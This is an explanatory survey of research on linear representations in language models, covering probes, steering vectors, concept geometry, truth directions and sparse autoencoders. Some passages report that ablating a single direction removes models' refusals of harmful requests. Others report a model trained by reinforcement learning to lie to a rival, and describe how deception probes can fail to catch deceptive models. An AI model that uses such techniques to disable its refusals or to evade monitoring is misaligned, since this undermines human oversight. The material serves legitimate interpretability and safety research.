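They prove that if one activation vector changes the model's predictions least among those with a given probe reading (measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original predictions), it satisfies this equation. For a small step, dual steering amounts to adding $t\,\mathrm{Cov}_h(\gamma)^{-1} b_W$, where the covariance weights each token by its current probability. This is the same conversion as before, except that it now depends on the context.

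In one example, Gemma-3-4B continued a phrase about what it costs taxpayers "to build and", and the goal was to change the next word from "maintain" to "maintains". Adding the probe vector directly shifted a lot of probability to unrelated tokens such as "to" along the way, but dual steering moved it straight from "maintain" to "maintains".

### Concepts with no opposite

Many concepts don't come in word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives the example of truthfulness, and Lee and colleagues give the Golden Gate Bridge. A pair can also fit several concepts. "King" and "queen" differ in both gender and first letter, and they are adjacent ranks in a deck of cards.

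Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the theory to features such as "is an animal", which they define by the set of tokens that have the feature. Adding the feature's vector, $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, must make animal words more likely without changing the odds between any two animal words, or between any two other words. If adding it raised the odds of "dog" over "cat", the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "dog".

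All animal tokens therefore have the same dot product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, and all other tokens share a different value. With a suitable choice of origin, this second value is 0. The gap between the two values lets us give the vector a length, whereas word pairs gave only a direction. Vectors with lengths can be added and subtracted, so we can use them to describe hierarchies.

Every bird is an animal, and Park and colleagues prove that in this case

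$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

after whitening. The difference $\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}$ shifts probability from other animals to birds, and adding $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ must not affect that balance, so the two have to be orthogonal. The vector for "bird" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus a part at right angles to it. If "animal" were (2, 0, 0), "bird" could be (2, 1, 0) and "mammal" (2, 0, 1). The cosine similarity of "bird" and "mammal" would then be 0.8, because of the part they share.

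A category with several values, such as mammal, bird and fish, becomes a *polytope*, a shape with one corner for each value. If the model can give these values any combination of probabilities, the shape is a *simplex*, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. Three corners on one line would not be enough, because any step along the line that made fish more likely would also change the odds between mammals and birds.

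Park and colleagues tested this on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each category's vector in Gemma-2B from 70% of its words. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the remaining 30% scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. They found similar results for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B.

They also added the vector for a contrast between two broad categories and measured the average change in log-odds, both for that contrast and for a narrower one:

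| Vector added | Change | Narrower contrast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 | mammal → reptile | −0.06 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 | crystal → food | 0.38 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 | athlete → player | −0.15 |

The narrower contrasts barely changed on average, but individual word pairs did change. For mammals and reptiles, the standard deviation was 1.22, and a shift of that size changes the odds between two words by a factor of more than three.

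### Would random vectors look the same?

The theory predicts that many vectors will be orthogonal, but random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2024) argues that the reported geometry would therefore appear whatever the model had learned.

They ran Park and colleagues' code on other word lists, examples of which appear in an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. One list grouped words under emotions such as joy and sadness. Another consisted of nonsense categories, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The nonsense categories showed the same right angles and simplices as the animal categories. The animal categories also showed them when the researchers replaced the unembedding matrix with a random, untrained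 one.

Whitening is part of the explanation. In a model with as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors orthogonal, and then any made-up hierarchy fits the theory. Suppose that *a* to *f* are six orthogonal token vectors of length 1. We call the first three tokens "bleggs", and the first of these is also a "lant". If each category's vector is the average of its tokens, then

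$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = 0.$$

Golechha and colleagues use sums instead of averages, which would give −2, but the argument also works with averages. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be orthogonal. But two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

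The polytopes are no evidence that the model has learned anything about the categories they represent. Mammals, birds and fish form a triangle, but so do almost any three random points. The near-zero overlaps between separable concepts are weak evidence, because unrelated vectors would have them too.

Golechha and colleagues expected opposite emotions to have opposite vectors. Joy and sadness are a less convincing example because the features are "is a joy word" and "is a sadness word", and a context such as "she was overcome with" makes both kinds of word more likely. We can still steer from joy to sadness by adding the sadness vector minus the joy vector.

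One of several controls in the published version of Park and colleagues' paper replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the right angles disappeared. Lee and colleagues point out that this shows very little, because if a child vector *c* and a random vector *r* are orthogonal, then (*c* − *r*) · *r* equals −‖*r*‖², which can't be zero. If the two vectors have equal length, the cosine similarity between *c* − *r* and *r* is about −0.7.

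A better control is to shuffle the unembedding vectors so that they are assigned to the wrong words. When Park and colleagues did this, parent and child categories were still orthogonal, which they explain by the fact that a child's words are a subset of its parent's, as in the example with bleggs. They then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The real vectors stayed nearly orthogonal, while the shuffled ones reached cosine similarities of around −0.2. Shuffled categories are similar only to the extent that they share words, whereas real animal words also resemble animal words outside the sample.

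The best evidence against the objection is that sibling categories such as "bird" and "mammal" had similar vectors in the real model but nearly orthogonal ones after shuffling. In the real model, similarity also followed distance in the WordNet hierarchy. The objection doesn't undermine the test on held-out words, because shuffled vectors scored close to 0 on it. Nor does it undermine the finding that word pairs share a direction, since Park, Choe and Veitch compared them with random pairs.

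The dispute also affects later work, such as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), which starts from the same transformed space. A right angle in that space isn't enough to show that a model treats two concepts as independent.

### Related concepts in the middle layers

These theorems apply only to the last layer. They depend on the softmax formula, which uses the dot products of the activations with the unembedding vectors, whereas an earlier layer's activations first pass through the rest of the network. Lee and colleagues warn that the theorems do not establish claims about middle layers. Park and colleagues themselves call the geometry of the internal layers an open question.

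In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) studied middle layers without whitening. They built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, from ten pairs of antonyms each. They compared the axes with a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on the same scales.

The words' positions along the axes correlated with the human ratings in both Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. The weakest correlations were above 0.3 and the strongest above 0.8. The axes were far from orthogonal, and the cosine similarity between two axes closely tracked the correlation between people's ratings on the two scales. The top three dimensions explained more than 45% of the axes' variance in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the axes had been orthogonal and equally long, no three dimensions could have explained more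 than 9.4%.

These overlaps predicted the side effects of steering. Kozlowski and Boutyline added an axis to the activations at a word such as "piano" and prompted the model to rate the word on another scale. Steering a word towards "beautiful" also tended to make the model rate it as softer. These side effects were larger for axes with higher cosine similarity. Both the side effects and the intended effects were smaller in the 70B model.

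The random-vector objection doesn't apply here, because random axes would be nearly orthogonal. The overlaps could still have other causes. The beautiful–ugly axis is a difference of averages, and beautiful things are mostly good, so it may contain some of the good–bad axis even if the model stores the two separately. Later layers might also create overlap by inferring, for example, that a beautiful piano has a soft sound.

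The results don't contradict the theory of Park, Choe and Veitch, which predicts right angles only for causally separable concepts, at the last layer and under a particular inner product. But they suggest that steering a model in its middle layers with a difference of averages is likely to change related concepts too.

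## Evidence from probes and from steering

The theorems about the softmax cover only the last layer. For earlier layers, most of the evidence for linear features comes from experiments in which researchers either read a property from the activations with a linear probe or change the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes.

### What each kind of test can show

To train a linear probe, researchers collect texts with known labels, record the activation vectors at one layer, and fit a vector *b* whose dot product with the activations predicts the labels. If the probe works on new texts, the property is linearly accessible at that layer. But this doesn't show that the model uses the property, since the probe's accuracy would be the same if no later layer used it. Probes on Llama-2-13B, for example, could predict the exclusive-or of two properties even when it seemed useless to the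 model.

Interventions test whether a direction matters for the output. Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the activations. *Ablation* removes whatever lies along a direction. For a vector *a* of length 1, it replaces the activation vector *h* with

$$h - (a \cdot h)\,a.$$

*Patching* replaces the amount along *a* with the amount from another text, whose activation vector is *h*\*:

$$h + (a \cdot h^* - a \cdot h)\,a.$$

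If the output changes as predicted, later layers respond to the change, but this doesn't show that *a* is a variable the model normally uses. Suppose the first of two coordinates is 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones but has no effect on later layers, while the second does affect them but is 0 for every normal text. Patching a positive text, (1, 0), with the value from a negative text, (−1, 0), along the direction (1, 1) gives (0, −1). The second coordinate is now −1, so the output changes through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues warned of such illusions in 2024.

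### Controls

The most basic control for a probe is to test it on data it was not trained on. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a probe can fit any labels on 4,096 linearly independent activation vectors, because finding *b* means solving 4,096 equations with 4,096 unknowns. High accuracy on the training data may therefore be no evidence that the layer represents the feature.

Researchers use random labels to measure how much of a probe's success comes from the probe's own flexibility. They shuffle the labels, train the same kind of probe again and compare the results. A stricter version gives every word a fixed random label. A probe that predicts these labels for the same words in new sentences has memorised the words, so a probe for a real property of words needs to score higher than that.

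The control for a steering experiment is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. Any large enough change to the activations will disturb a model, so the steering vector should have a much greater effect than the random one.

None of these controls reveals whether a probe detects the labeled property or another one correlated with it. If all the positive reviews in a dataset are longer than the negative ones, a probe that detects only length will do well on held-out reviews from the same dataset. The best protection is to test the probe on a new dataset where the two properties are uncorrelated.

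### Two ways to estimate a direction

Logistic regression is the usual way to train a probe for a yes-or-no feature. It looks for the vector *b* and constant *c* that make

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b \cdot h + c)}}$$

as close as possible to 1 for texts that have the feature and to 0 for the rest. The other estimate, the *difference of means* between texts with and without the feature, needs no such search.

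The earlier example with $a_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0)$ and $a_{\text{happy}} = (1, 1)$ shows how the results can differ. Take four texts, one for each combination:

| Text | Activations |
|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) |
| Cat only | (1, 0) |
| Happy only | (1, 1) |
| Cat and happy | (2, 1) |

The two cat texts average (1.5, 0.5) and the other two average (0.5, 0.5), so the difference of means is (1, 0), which is the representation vector. This vector is a poor classifier because "cat only" and "happy only" both have a dot product of 1 with it. When a line can separate the two groups perfectly, logistic regression approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between them, which here is (1, −1). This is the probe vector, and its dot product is 1 with both cat texts and 0 with the other two.

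Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use the same reasoning to argue that logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth. In practice the two estimates are often closer than in this example, because researchers usually penalise large weights. The difference of means is exact here only because happiness is equally common in both groups.

### Sentiment

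In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. They filled a short movie-review template with either positive or negative adjectives and verbs, then used five methods to estimate a sentiment direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, logistic regression and the difference of means gave almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The two least similar directions had a similarity of 0.73, while a random direction never exceeded 0.03.

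They then patched each direction in Pythia-1.4B, swapping the sentiment value between a positive and a negative text. The table shows how often this reversed the model's prediction, for reviews from the template and for phrases from real reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank:

| Direction | Template | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
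| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Distributed alignment search trains a direction so that patching it changes the output. The direction is therefore more likely to act through a pathway that the model does not normally use, and Tigges and colleagues warn that the method may overfit. Its direction nevertheless transferred best to real reviews. All the fitted directions clearly outperformed the random one, but their performance dropped substantially from the template to real text.

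Ablation gave further evidence. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer of Pythia-2.8B reduced its accuracy from 100% to 62% on real reviews it had classified correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas reduced accuracy to 82%, so the model apparently collects the sentiment of a phrase at the comma that follows it, which a probe applied only to emotional words would miss.

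It is less clear whether sentiment is one feature. Tigges and colleagues suspect that their sentiment direction may be the main component of several more specific ones. They also found a direction for emotionally charged words in general. If *x* is that direction and *y* is the sentiment direction, we can describe the same activations with a "positive" vector *x* + *y* and a "negative" vector *x* − *y*, much as we could replace "cat" and "car" with their mixtures. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether sentiment depends on usage as well as on a shared direction, using pairs of texts that describe the same event in positive and negative terms.

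### Place and time

Sentiment experiments mostly compare two extremes. Places and dates are a harder test because a probe has to get the distances between many values right.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters the names of places, people and works, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They put the activation vectors into the rows of a matrix *A* and the coordinates or dates into a matrix *Y*, and fitted a probe by *ridge regression*, which minimises

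$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W\|^2.$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. The place names covered the whole world, the United States and New York City.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) compared their linear probes with nonlinear ones, and took the comparison as evidence that the models represent location linearly. As another control, they held out whole blocks of the data, such as all the places in one country. If a model stored only which country a place is in, a linear probe could still predict latitude quite well by assigning each country a typical latitude. The probe couldn't do this for a country missing from its training data.

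Lee and colleagues note that the probes improved up to about the middle layers and then levelled off. In the terms used earlier, these results are evidence of linear accessibility rather than linear representation. For instance, a model could place the year *t* at the point (*t*, *t*²). The first coordinate would give the year perfectly, but no fixed vector would move every date forward by a decade. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same data, with 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. It found curved representations of both time and place in Llama 2 7B.

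### True and false statements

A direction for truth would be especially useful, since it might reveal when a model outputs a statement that it represents as false. However, such a direction is hard to distinguish from one for likelihood, because true sentences also tend to be more likely.

Marks and Tegmark tried to separate truth from likelihood in Llama-2 models. Their datasets contained simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated versions such as "The city of Paris is not in France". Truth and the probability of the text correlated at 0.85 for positive statements about cities. The correlation was −0.63 for the negated ones, because "France" is a likely word after "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the sentence false. They also trained probes on text that was merely likely or unlikely. These probes did worse than chance on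 datasets where truth and likelihood were negatively correlated, so the truth probes can't be detecting likelihood alone.

Truth probes transferred surprisingly well in the larger models. Probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. But the directions that separated true from false for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model, and aligned only in the 70-billion-parameter model. A probe trained on one kind of statement in the smaller model could easily have learned something narrower than truth.

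For the causal test, Marks and Tegmark asked the models to label statements about Spanish words as true or false, and added each direction while the model was processing a false statement. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuinely true ones:

| Training data | Method | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 |
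| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The two methods classified these statements about equally well, but in the smaller model the difference of means had a far larger effect. We would expect this if logistic regression finds a vector for reading and the difference of means finds one closer to the vector for writing.

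In the last row, a direction for likely text changed the models' verdicts almost as much as the truth directions did, although it detected truth poorly. A steering effect is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents truth. One reason for the result may be that truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements used for the test, but Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain it. They also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

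A truth direction could also partly track what kind of text the model is reading, depending on how it arises. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on data where true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. Telling the two apart helped the model predict what came next, and it learned to separate them linearly.

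### Refusal and other behaviours

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction could control whether a range of open chat models refused requests. Removing the direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is some of the clearest evidence that one direction can mediate a complex behaviour, because the experiments both suppressed and induced refusal. But they don't settle what the direction represents. We would expect the same results whether it represents that the request is harmful or that the model is about to refuse.

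Later work found similar effects for other behaviours. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Agarwal and colleagues that tested refusal, hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, truthfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. In a model with 28 layers, both probing and steering worked best at layer 15. Studies of sentiment and political views also found the strongest effects in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained why.

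### Whether a direction keeps its meaning

All these experiments used short texts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (January 2026) tested what happens to a factuality direction in longer ones.

Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-or-no questions and gave the model each question with both possible answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" followed by "Yes" or by "No". At the answer token, they recorded the activations and trained a logistic regression to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. For each question *q*, let φ(*q*, *a*⁺) be the probe's score for the factual answer and φ(*q*, *a*⁻) its score for the other one. The *margin* is the sum over all questions of

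$$\varphi(q, a^+) - \varphi(q, a^-).$$

A positive margin means that the probe gets the answers the right way round overall, and a negative one that it gets them backwards.

In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. The margin for new science questions became negative. The probe might therefore have learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give, which matches the factual answer only when the model is supposed to be honest. To rule this out, they trained new probes on questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the factually correct answer as factual. They used these more robust probes in all their later experiments.

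They then replayed conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. After each conversation, the margin stayed positive for generic questions but became negative for questions on the conversation's topic. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows its accuracy before and after:

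| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0.0% |

A real conversation with Gemma about consciousness produced much the same flip as the script written by another model. The flip appeared in most layers where the probe worked at all. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed somewhat weaker flips, and the 4-billion version showed little change. In Qwen3 14B, Lampinen and colleagues reproduced only the opposite-day result, because that model was too unreliable on the harder questions even without a conversation.

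Further experiments tested what causes the flip. When the script was an argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Science-fiction stories, including one about a language model that becomes conscious, caused much smaller shifts. When the researchers followed the chakras conversation with a turn in which the model criticised its earlier answers, the margin moved partway back but stayed below zero.

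### What the flip means

Lampinen and colleagues think it more likely that the model's representations follow the role it is playing than that the model changed what it represents as true. Such a change should not reverse with every turn of an argument. It does fit the stable generic facts, though, because a conversation about chakras gives no reason to revise the physics of sound.

Another experiment on role-play found much smaller changes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) made Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play historical figures such as Darwin. They used truth probes to score false claims that the figure would have believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, training Llama on answers in character raised the scores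 of these claims by only 0.05. Training that made the model broadly prone to harmful behaviour, known as *emergent misalignment*, raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities and their perpetrators by 0.28.

Role-play had some effect. When the model was prompted to play the character, false claims that the character believed lost less of their score than other false claims on the same subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues took their readings from statements in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues took theirs from the model's own answers, but moving the statements into the model's turn made no significant difference. The two groups' results may instead differ because of the long conversations, the yes-or-no format or the models.

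Alternatively, the probe may never have measured factuality. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how this can happen using a simple game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give the opposite answer to a rival. The true answer and the required answer are always opposite with a rival but identical with an ally, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be reading either one.

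Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to the rival every time, and measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen trial with a bit of 1 scores higher than one with a bit of 0. A probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials, where guessing would give 0.5. It was almost perfectly backwards, which someone could take as a sign that the model had hidden the truth. Yet a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. It can't have managed this by combining "required answer" with "ally or rival", because truth is the exclusive-or of the two. (The second probe also had twice as much training data, and since the prompt stated the bit, it may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt.)

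This ambiguity matters for catching deceptive models. Jayabahu cites a 2025 study in which deception probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, and a 2026 study in which the average fell to 0.376 on new kinds of text after further reinforcement learning. The second result might mean that the models stopped representing the truth, or only that the probes had learned something else. Retraining a probe for each situation can also mislead. On one prompt version for Llama-3.1-8B, a retrained probe scored 0.080 on rival trials and an older probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials.

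Like Jayabahu's rival trials, the opposite-day examples in Lampinen and colleagues' training data separate the true answer from the expected one, but they do so in only one way. A direction for "what my current character would sincerely maintain" would fit all the training data, because someone playing opposite day does not sincerely mean the wrong answers. It would also flip on the topic of a role-play, stay stable on generic facts, swing back and forth in an argument and move little after a story.

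The remaining possibility is that the direction itself changed meaning. In one sense it can't have. The input to a feature is the whole text so far, including the conversation, so a fixed probe computes the same function of the input from beginning to end. This function agrees with "the answer is factual" in short contexts and disagrees in some long ones, which makes the researchers' label the thing that fails. (For questions like "Do you experience qualia?", the factual answer is also open to dispute, which is partly why Lampinen and colleagues added the chakras conversation.)

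A direction could still change meaning in another sense if later layers began to use it differently. A separate steering experiment suggests this can happen. Lampinen and colleagues found a vector at the token before the answer that made Gemma more likely to say yes. After the chakras conversation, adding the same vector made Gemma more likely to say no to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, the vector's effect changed little. But this was a different vector at a different position, so we can't infer from this result how the model uses the factuality direction.

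On balance, the evidence suggests that the direction more likely tracks what the model's current role treats as correct than reflects a change in what the model represents as true. A more direct test would be to train a probe on true and false answers from many different role-plays and see whether it works in new ones. Until then, a factuality probe can't be relied on to detect lies in long conversations, even if it passes every test on short prompts.

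### When steering vectors fail

Steering can also fail on short prompts of the same kind as those used to produce the vector. In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, posted online in February 2026), Braun looked for measures that predict these failures.

Braun tested steering vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat using 36 datasets of questions with two possible answers, each dataset about one behaviour. A question about impatience, for example, offers $10 now or $100 after a week. For each of 250 questions, Braun recorded the activations at layer 13 with the impatient answer and with the patient one, and subtracted the patient activations from the impatient ones. The steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun then tested whether adding it raised the logit of the impatient answer relative to the patient one on 500 new questions.

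On average, the steering vector pushed the model in the intended direction, but for about a third of the questions it pushed the model the opposite way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

One predictor of success was *directional agreement*, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. If two questions give the differences (1, 1) and (1, −1), the steering vector is (1, 0) and its cosine similarity with each is 0.71. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the steering vector is the same, but the similarity drops to 0.32 because most of each difference cancels out. Individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones.

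The other measure was how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. Let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be the average projections of the two groups, and $v_+$ and $v_-$ their variances. The *discriminability index* is

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(v_+ + v_-)/2}}.$$

With averages of 1 and −1, *d'* is 2 if both variances are 1, and falls to 1 if both are 4. Steering vectors with a higher *d'* had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions. Both measures need only the activations used to build the vector, so researchers can use them to identify a bad vector before applying it.

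Braun also found that logistic regression separated the two groups almost completely, even in datasets that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that the model represents these behaviours linearly and that the difference of means merely finds the wrong direction, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activation vectors used to train the classifier. The vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so the classifier could probably have separated them perfectly even with random labels.

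Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly best. Different kinds could produce almost orthogonal steering vectors for the same behaviour, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet the same datasets tended to be hard to steer with all seven. More data would not have helped much either, since the vector for most datasets had nearly stopped changing after 150 pairs.

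Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well. The results fit this explanation, but they are correlations from one model, with steering at one layer. The datasets could also be the cause, if a label such as "impatient" groups together questions that the model handles with several unrelated features. Tan and colleagues, whose 2024 study Braun builds on, found that largely the same datasets were hard to steer in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat. They also traced some of the failures to a much simpler cause, a preference for particular answer tokens such as "A" over "B".

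## Sparse autoencoders: learning functions and directions together

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to express a model's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large set. For each feature, it learns both the direction and a function that sets the direction's strength in the sum. Probes and steering vectors require a researcher to choose a property first, such as sentiment or truth, but an SAE does not.

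### From activations to features and back

Researchers first run a language model on a large amount of text and record its activation vectors at one layer. For each activation vector *h*, the SAE's *encoder* computes one number per feature. It takes the dot product of *h* with a vector $b_i$, adds a constant $c_i$, and replaces negative results with zero. The *decoder* then multiplies each number by another vector, $a_i$, and adds everything up:

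$$\hat z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(b_i \cdot h + c_i), \qquad \hat h = a_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \hat z_i\, a_i.$$

Here $a_0$ is a constant vector and *m* is the number of features, which is usually several times larger than the number of dimensions. Training adjusts all the vectors and constants to minimise

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \hat z_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large strengths and pushes most of them to zero. Most training recipes fix the length of every $a_i$ at 1, because otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty by halving the strengths and doubling the vectors.

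The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If only one feature is present, with a true strength of *z*, the value *s* that minimises $(z-s)^2 + \lambda s$ is *z* − λ/2. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest strengths for each activation vector. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and describes several other ways to limit how many features are active.

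In the earlier example with cats and happiness, the probe vectors would be the encoder vectors and the representation vectors would be the decoder vectors. The encoder would turn (5, 3) into strengths of 2 and 3, and the decoder would turn these back into (5, 3). (One of the decoder vectors in that example is longer than 1.)

The language model turns a text into activations and the encoder turns the activations into strengths, so each $\hat z_i$ is a function of the text. The decoder vector $a_i$ is a candidate for the representation vector. But the training loss measures only sparsity and reconstruction accuracy, so a low loss doesn't show that the language model uses the feature.

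### Why the encoder and decoder vectors differ

One reason is interference, which also makes probe vectors differ from representation vectors. Another is that the encoder only approximates *sparse coding*. Given the decoder vectors, sparse coding finds the best strengths for each activation vector by searching for a sparse combination that rebuilds it. An SAE replaces this search with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) explains that the result may be worse than the best sparse combination, a difference called the *amortization gap*.

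The layer that stored "cat" along (1, 0), "happy" along (1, 1) and "formal" along (0, 1) has such a gap. If only one feature is present at a time, a search recovers every strength exactly. An encoder can read "cat" with the vector (1, −1), because the ReLU turns the negative reading for formal texts into zero. But it can't read "happy" exactly. To give zero for cat and formal texts of every strength, both numbers in the encoder vector and the added constant would have to be zero or negative, and the encoder would then give zero for happy texts too.

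### From 4,000 features to millions

SAEs became popular in 2023. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, many of them interpretable. Cunningham and colleagues reported similar results with other language models that year.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The best-known feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Fixing its strength at a high value made the model steer conversations towards the bridge, and this version became known as Golden Gate Claude.

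SAEs are still in use. In June 2026, Anthropic described using them to search transcripts of worrying behaviour for features related to distress or to a model's awareness that it is being tested. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations. To reduce this volume, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme trained an SAE on the average activation vector of each turn in a conversation. A model acting as judge chose this SAE's features as the better description of a whole turn 77% of the time. But the features were worse for identifying the right turn from a set of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for an ordinary SAE.

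### What a label leaves out

SAE features don't come with names, so researchers usually name each one based on the texts that activate it most. These texts show what is present when the feature fires, but not how often the same thing appears without activating it.

Such misses were common in Anthropic's July 2024 sensitivity test of three features, labelled "brain sciences", "transit infrastructure" and "popular tourist attractions". A feature counted as firing if it was active on any of the 128 tokens in a snippet, yet the features did not fire in most of the snippets that contained their concepts. For example, a passage about why nerve fibres do not grow through scar tissue scored 10 out of 10 for relevance to brain science but did not activate the brain-science feature.

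Other features responded to more of the snippets but were often less specific. The one that fired most often on brain science seemed to detect descriptions of experiments with human subjects. Some of the missed cases activated narrower features, such as one that fired close to the word "brain". But the researchers couldn't account for every clear instance this way.

The SAE may also be too small. In the same update, Chris Olah pointed out that an SAE with 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude could answer questions about individual coffee shops and street corners. There are probably at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE, most of them very rare.

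A convincing label is also only weak evidence that the language model learned the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study by Heap and colleagues that trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. In several of the settings tested, these SAEs had interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models.

### Splitting and absorption

The features an SAE finds often change as the SAE gets larger. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, it split into three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded text. If a model has one true set of features, a larger SAE should instead find the same features as a smaller one and add more.

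*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs of different sizes by adding features from larger ones to smaller ones. Some of the added features improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller SAEs had missed, while others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAEs already captured.

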